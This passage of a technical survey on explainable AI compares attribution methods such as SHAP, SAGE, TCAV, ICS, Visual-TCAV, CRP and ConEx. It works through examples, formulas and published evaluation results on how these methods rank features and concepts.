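The output equals $x_1$ for all four records, and its average over the dataset is $0$. At $(1, 0)$, the output is $1$. If SHAP adds $x_1$ first, it combines $x_1 = 1$ with the four recorded values of $x_2$. The outputs are $1$ for the two zeros and $-3$ for the other two values, so their average is $-1$, and $x_1$ receives $-1$. If SHAP adds $x_2$ first, the average output stays at $0$, and $x_1$ then receives $1$. SHAP averages the two orders, so $x_1$ scores zero. The same happens at $(-1, 0)$ with the signs reversed, and $x_1$ also scores zero for the other two records. Its mean absolute relevance is therefore zero, and SHAP attributes the output entirely to $x_2$.

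This happens because combinations such as $(1, 1)$ never occur in the data but affect the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column separately before computing the scores, so that the dataset includes these combinations. In the example, shuffling makes the mean absolute relevance of $x_1$ equal to $0.5$ on average. They proved that if a feature's scores are zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the feature has no effect on the model for those combinations. They also proved a weaker guarantee for small scores. If the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's mean absolute relevance is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$.

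This guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 40 features, $d^2$ is 1,600, so a mean absolute relevance of $0.001$ allows a mean squared error of up to $1.6$. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. The error is also an average over the shuffled data, which may contain few realistic records. They constructed their counterexample deliberately and do not show how often trained models behave this way. They recommend other methods for removing features, but shuffling is an easy precaution for analysts who already use SHAP for this.

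### Testing a global ranking

A common test of a ranking is to remove the top features and check whether the model's output or accuracy falls faster than when other features are removed. The removed values have to be replaced with something, and an unsuitable replacement can produce inputs absent from the training data. In the example with two equal columns, let the model be $f = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$. The second term is zero for every real record, so the model is always correct. Shuffling $x_2$ makes the columns differ in half of the records on average and raises the mean squared error from $0$ to $8$, while always predicting zero would give an error of $1$. A ranking that puts $x_2$ near the top would therefore pass the test, even though the term containing $x_2$ never affects a real prediction.

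Retraining a model on the remaining features avoids such inputs. Covert and colleagues trained models on several thousand subsets of features per dataset and compared each model's performance with the total importance of its features. These are some of the correlations:

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation importance | Removing one feature and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
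| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 |

SAGE was hardly better than permutation importance, which is much simpler. Removing one feature at a time failed when there were many features, because the others could usually replace it. But retraining measures how much information the features contain, and the retrained models may use them differently from the original one. If a model computes $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, removing $x_1$ and retraining causes no loss, so a ranking that correctly puts $x_1$ first would appear wrong.

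An analyst can also check whether several explanation methods agree. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proposes merging the rankings from Integrated Gradients, LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT. Agreement is limited evidence, though, because Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 are identical in some networks and so can agree even when the baseline is a poor choice.

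More recent evidence compares rankings with measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The researchers ranked these features by their SHAP scores for one example or by their average scores over many examples. They then correlated each ranking with the features' causal effects on individual examples:

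| Model | Features compared | SHAP for the example | Average SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | top features from both rankings | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | only features active in the example | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | top features from both rankings | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network | only features active in the example | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The average ranking did badly in the first comparison because it included features that were important in other examples but absent from the one being explained. Among active features, it was at least as good as the individual scores at identifying which had the largest effects. The individual scores were better at predicting whether an active feature would raise or lower the output, since the direction of a feature's effect can vary between examples.

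## Measuring the average contribution of concepts

Suppose the logit of a class is $3p + q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the amounts of two concepts, and every input in the class has $p = 0$ and $q = 2$. Moving towards either concept raises the logit, so both have a TCAV score of 1. However, their average contributions, measured from a baseline where both amounts are zero, are $0$ for $p$ and $2$ for $q$. Averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs would give $3$ for $p$ and $1$ for $q$, which ranks $p$ first even though it contributes nothing to the logit for any of these inputs.

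Relevance pooling would give the right answer if $p$ and $q$ were input features, but concepts usually aren't. Several methods therefore compute relevance inside the network, assign it to concepts and average the result over a class.

### Integrating sensitivity along a path

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients. Their score for one input, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), is

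$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \big[(f_l(x) - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + t\,(f_l(x) - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt ,$$

where $a'$ is the baseline's activations. The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline along the CAV. The second is the average conceptual sensitivity on the straight path between them. In the opening example, the distance along $p$ is zero, so its score is $0$, while $q$ gets $2 \times 1 = 2$. Schrouff and colleagues explain the predicted probability instead of the logit, but the formula works for either. For a whole class, they take the signed average of the scores.

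The next table returns to the four inputs used earlier to introduce the TCAV score, with the logit $2a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2$, the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a baseline of zero:

| Activations | Logit | Sensitivity at the input | Distance along CAV | Average sensitivity on path | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.36 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.82 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
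| $(2, 2)$ | 2 | −0.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.68 |
| **Average** | **1.75** | **0.6** | | | **1.46** |

The last input has a negative sensitivity but a positive ICS, because the amount of the concept already present raised its logit, while adding more would lower it. For the first input, the ICS is larger than the logit. The perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ has a score of $-0.36$, and the two scores add up to the logit, $1$. Conservation therefore holds for a full set of perpendicular directions, but one concept's score can exceed the output.

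With a fixed baseline, reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same. A positive score can mean that the concept is present and raises the output, or that the input has less of the concept than the baseline and the concept would lower the output.

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on pictures of red and green bars. They trained one network to recognise the bars' orientation and another to recognise their colour. Colour and orientation were independent, and changing a bar's colour changed the orientation network's output by only 0.001 on average. TCAV still showed a significant effect of colour in two of that network's three layers. Balancing the examples would have removed the correlation in Goyal and colleagues' bar pictures, but it does not always prevent TCAV from showing a significant effect for a concept that barely changes the network's output.

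The methods were compared on a concept's score in the network trained to recognise it minus its score in the other network. For TCAV this difference should be 0.5, because a concept should score 1 if the network uses it and 0.5 if the network ignores it. Across the six combinations of two concepts and three layers, the median difference was 0 in three cases, 0.93 in one and 1 in two, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1 in five of the six. For ICS with a black image as the baseline, the medians lay between 0.33 and 0.56, with much narrower intervals.

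For the "basketball" class of an ImageNet network, TCAV scored the ball, hoop, floor and jersey all at 1, while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV also scored gender at 0.85 and race at 0.91, but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network is unbiased. The classifier behind the race CAV was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the game concepts, and a poor CAV can itself produce a low ICS.

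They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with class-level scores and 82% with both class-level scores and scores for the picture. Many of the pictures were borderline, so a class average was of little use. The picture's own scores also gave participants a strong hint, because a large contribution to the zebra probability usually means the probability is high. On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

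### Adding a location

ICS does not show where in a picture the network finds the concept, as *Less is More* (2024) points out. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add this for convolutional networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a CAV as the difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Multiply each channel's activations by its weight and add them up at every position. After removing negative values and rescaling, this gives a concept map $M$ with values from 0 to 1.
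3. Compute Integrated Gradients for the layer's activations, starting from zero. Keep only the positive scores and rescale them. Their sum becomes the rise in the class's logit from the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class.
4. Multiply the rescaled scores $\hat R$ by the concept map and by the channel weights $\hat w$, whose negative values become 0 and whose largest value becomes 1.

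The concept's attribution is the sum over positions $s$ and channels $c$:

$$A(x) = \sum_s M_s \sum_c \hat w_c \, \hat R_{s,c} .$$

Suppose there is one position with $M = 1$ and two channels with rescaled scores of $0.75$ and $0.25$. If the averaged CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the channel weights become $0.75$ and $1$, and the attribution is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.25 \approx 0.81$. The method discards negative scores, so unlike a TCAV score, it cannot show that a concept lowers a logit.

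De Santis and colleagues get a class-level result by averaging the attribution over 200 pictures. If a concept appears only in some pictures of the class, such as pews in pictures of churches, they average over those pictures alone. This removes the effect of the concept's frequency, as the average per occurrence does for words. If $p$ in the opening example were $1$ in a tenth of the inputs and $0$ in the rest, its average contribution would be $0.3$ over the whole class but $3$ over the inputs that contain it. The first average describes the class's outputs, and the second describes the concept's effect when it is present. If $p$ is always zero, the second average is undefined, and an analyst should report that instead of looking for pictures from another class.

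The validation improves on Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. De Santis and colleagues again used pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks, adding a letter in a coloured square to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures. They then tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong letter. Unlike removing a caption, adding a wrong letter makes the tag conflict with the object, so the network's prediction cannot match both.

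Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. The attributions broadly matched this drop, shifting from the objects to the tags, but TCAV scores were high for both in every network trained with tags. The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to classify anything without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra, so the near-zero attribution for the "Z" tag was correct. However, no attribution in this test represented the absence of the other two tags, and the researchers found the rule by studying the network's predictions.

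The test for larger networks was to remove the part of the activations along each concept's averaged CAV and measure the class's logit. For ResNet50V2 on ImageNet, the average logit after removal was 14.2 for the concepts with the highest attribution, 18.4 for those ranked second and 18.9 for those ranked third. A lower logit means that the removed concept mattered more, so the results matched the attribution ranking. But the attribution and the removal use the same CAV, so this test cannot show whether the CAV represents the intended concept.

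They also gave the explanations to the language model GPT-5 and asked whether the object or the tag had mattered more. GPT-5 was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV and 66% with Integrated Gradients heatmaps. This comparison is less informative because Visual-TCAV prints a number for each concept, so GPT-5 only had to pick the larger number.

### Following relevance through internal units

An analyst can start from units the network already has instead of choosing the concepts first. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extended LRP in this way in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, runs the backward pass as usual until it reaches a chosen layer. There it sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero, then continues to the input, producing a heatmap for those channels alone.

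In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain LRP, the output was $11$, and the hidden neurons had relevances of $8$ and $3$. Keeping only the first neuron's relevance gives the two inputs scores of $4$ and $4$, while keeping only the second's gives them $-1$ and $4$. The two heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP scores, $3$ and $8$.

If the LRP rules conserve relevance, the relevance of a channel is the sum of its heatmap. An analyst can average this sum over the examples in a class, which is the pooling formula with channels as the feature groups. Each neuron in a layer belongs to only one channel, so no relevance is counted twice within a layer. Adding the relevance of channels from different layers would count the same relevance more than once, because it passes through each layer.

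These channels have no names, so Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which a channel has the highest relevance for a class, crop them to the relevant part and let a person decide what they have in common. They choose pictures by relevance rather than activation because a channel can respond strongly to something that does not affect the prediction. In an ImageNet network, a group of channels seemed to detect "white strokes", judging by the pictures that activated them most. The pictures chosen by relevance showed that the network used these channels to detect writing, including a watermark on pictures of safes.

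One of those channels was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures carried similar watermarks. For pumas and spider webs, it responded to the whiskers and the web. Averaging its relevance over the whole dataset would combine a spurious clue with legitimate ones, so an analyst should average by class and look at the example pictures for each.

Channels with similar activations can also have opposite effects. Four channels responded to buttons and keys, but those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop". Merging them into one "button" concept could make their contributions cancel out.

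To test CRP with people, Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around pictures and another to ignore it. They assigned 25 online participants to each explanation method and asked them whether the border had affected each prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM, a heatmap from a late layer | 75% | 53% |
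| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants rated CRP the least clear method, and *Less is More* argues that CRP's explanations contain more than people can take in at once. The participants also knew which clue to look for. The study concerns explanations of single predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about averages.

In a language model, the units can be attention heads, neurons or whole layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' LRP scores for such components predicted the effect of replacing them, at least on one narrow task, and an analyst could average these scores over many prompts. The units can also be features from a sparse autoencoder, but an average ranking of these can put features near the top that are absent from a given example. TCAV has the reverse problem in the opening example, where it gives the highest possible score to a concept absent from the whole class.

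### Finding and naming concepts automatically

In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model searches for them in pictures. This avoids both collecting examples by hand and naming channels afterwards. ConEx keeps attributes found in at least 15% of a class's pictures, provided that the attributes together cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

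ConEx computes each CAV as a difference of means, using 100 image segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. Cutting out the segments keeps most of the background out of the CAV. The remaining steps resemble Visual-TCAV's, with LRP in place of Integrated Gradients. For each image, ConEx multiplies the concept map by the weighted relevance of the channels and sums the result over all positions. The class-level score is the average of these sums.

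Elisha and colleagues tested the heatmaps by revealing or deleting the most relevant pixels first and tracking the class's probability. A better method gives a higher average probability during insertion and a lower one during deletion. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion and 8.5 for deletion, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the next best method. ConEx did worse, scoring 57.0 and 10.6, when they gave it CAVs built from whole images, as Visual-TCAV does.

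In a study, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time for ConEx and 58% for ACE, the earlier automatic method.

These results provide little evidence about the class-level scores. The tested heatmaps also weight each concept by how far the probability falls when ConEx blanks out that concept's region, which is close to what the deletion test measures. The class-level average omits these weights, and Elisha and colleagues did not compare it with known effects. GPT-4o is also unlikely to list "copyright tag" as an attribute of horses, so ConEx could miss the kind of clue that averaged heatmaps once revealed.

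### Errors from the direction and the baseline

An error in the CAV enters ICS twice, because $v$ appears in both factors. For the last layer of a two-class model with weights $w$, and a baseline with a probability of 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues derived

$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \cos^2\theta \; \big(P(x) - 0.5\big) ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$, and $P(x)$ is the predicted probability. If $P(x) = 0.9$, the score is $0.4$ for a CAV that points the same way as $w$, but only $0.1$ at an angle of 60 degrees. A random direction in a layer with 2,048 neurons would typically score about $0.0002$.

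This protects ICS from random CAVs, which can have a TCAV score of 0 or 1 in such a layer. But a score near zero can then come from a noisy CAV as well as from an irrelevant concept. In the bar pictures, reducing the number of examples from 30 per neuron to one for every ten neurons cut the measured contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that more reference examples reduce the random error. The average contribution should also settle more smoothly than a TCAV score, because an input with a sensitivity near zero adds almost nothing to the average, whereas it can switch between counting as 0 and 1 in the TCAV score.

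Entangled CAVs cause the opposite error. In the opening example, suppose the CAV for $p$ points partly along $q$, in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The distance along it is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and the slope is $3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3$. Their product gives a contribution of $3.6$ for $p$, although $p$ is absent and the whole logit is only $2$. With a CAV only 11 degrees off, the contribution would still be about $1.2$.

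Overlapping directions also cause double counting. With the correct CAV for $q$, the two contributions add up to $5.6$. In the Visual-TCAV example with two channels, a second concept with the averaged CAV $(0.8, 0.6)$ would have an attribution of $0.94$, and the two attributions would add up to $1.75$, although the total to be explained is $1$. De Santis and colleagues state that their attributions are not additive, because a concept such as "car" can include another such as "wheel". Adding them up or drawing them as a pie chart would therefore be a mistake.

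An analyst can prevent double counting by dividing the activations among the concepts before assigning credit. In the opening example, the activations $(0, 2)$ equal $0 \times (0.8, 0.6) + 2 \times (0, 1)$, which gives the correct contributions, $0$ and $2$. But for an input with $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, this method gives $3.75$ and $1.25$ instead of $3$ and $2$. The sum is correct, but $0.75$ of the contribution from $q$ is still assigned to the entangled CAV.

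The baseline matters as much as it does for input features. Schrouff and colleagues repeated their comparison of two networks on an existing collection by Yang and Kim (2019), who had pasted objects onto pictures of scenes. One network learned to recognise the objects and the other the scenes. These are the median differences in ICS for a ResNet50 with three baselines:

| Concept | Layer | Activations moved far against the concept | Black image | Neutral prediction |
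|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | last | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | last | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Dog | earlier | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bamboo forest | earlier | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The baseline affects both the size of the scores and the order of the two concepts. With the first baseline, $a - \lambda v$, ICS is the change in output between $a - \lambda v$ and $a$, so it depends on the step $\lambda$. For the input $(2, 2)$ in the four-input example, the contribution is $-0.32$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $0.32$ with $\lambda = 2$, compared with $1.68$ from a zero baseline.

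A plain image is not necessarily neutral either. The network trained on the orientation of bars gave a white image a 100% probability of being vertical. If that image is the baseline, there is almost no difference in probability to explain for a picture of a vertical bar.

De Santis and colleagues found Visual-TCAV less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Replacing the zero baseline with average activations or random noise changed the attributions by less than 0.03 on average and left the pictures in nearly the same order. However, they tested only concepts that typify their class, such as stripes for zebras, and compared the order of pictures rather than the order of concepts.

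### When a set of concepts is complete

Participants in Schrouff and colleagues' study wondered whether the chosen concepts covered everything that mattered. High scores do not show whether they did. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions.

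They measure completeness by how well the concepts can replace the layer's activations. For each part of an input, they compute the dot product of its activations with every concept vector and set small values to zero. They train a small network to rebuild the activations from these concept scores, then run the rest of the original model on the result. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}} .$$

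If the model is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and the concept scores allow 70%, then $\eta = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

Completeness measures a set of concepts as a whole, not each concept in it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, so each concept alone has a completeness of $0$, while the pair has a completeness of $1$. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts, and here it gives each $0.5$. It divides predictive power rather than the logit, as SAGE does for input features.

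A complete set of concepts can still be useless as an explanation. If the set includes "zebra" itself, that concept may be enough to recover the zebra predictions without showing which features the network uses to identify a zebra.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model completeness from attribution completeness. Model completeness means that the concepts retain enough information to recover the model's output. Attribution completeness means that the concepts' contributions and a baseline value add up to that output, which is conservation applied to concepts. A method can have model completeness without attribution completeness. For example, if the output is the product of two concept amounts, the amounts determine it exactly, but contributions measured by setting one amount at a time to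 zero add up to twice the output.

Kůr and colleagues study methods that convert activations into concept amounts and then rebuild the activations from them. They proved that

$$\text{attribution error} \le \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error} .$$

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the model's output and the output from the rebuilt activations. The additivity error is the typical difference between the output from the rebuilt activations and the sum of the contributions. If the rebuilding step and the rest of the model are both linear, apart from constants, the additivity error is zero. Setting a concept to zero, adding it alone to a zero baseline, and multiplying its amount by the gradient then all give the same contribution. If the rebuilding is also exact, the contributions add up to the model's output.

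The fidelity error is at most the typical rebuilding error multiplied by the steepest slope of the upper part of the network. With a rebuilding error of $0.2$ and a slope of at most $5$, the typical difference in the logit cannot exceed $1$. For a late layer followed only by a linear step, an analyst can calculate this limit from the weights. For earlier layers, the steepest slope may be very large, so running the model on the rebuilt activations and measuring the fidelity error directly is more useful.
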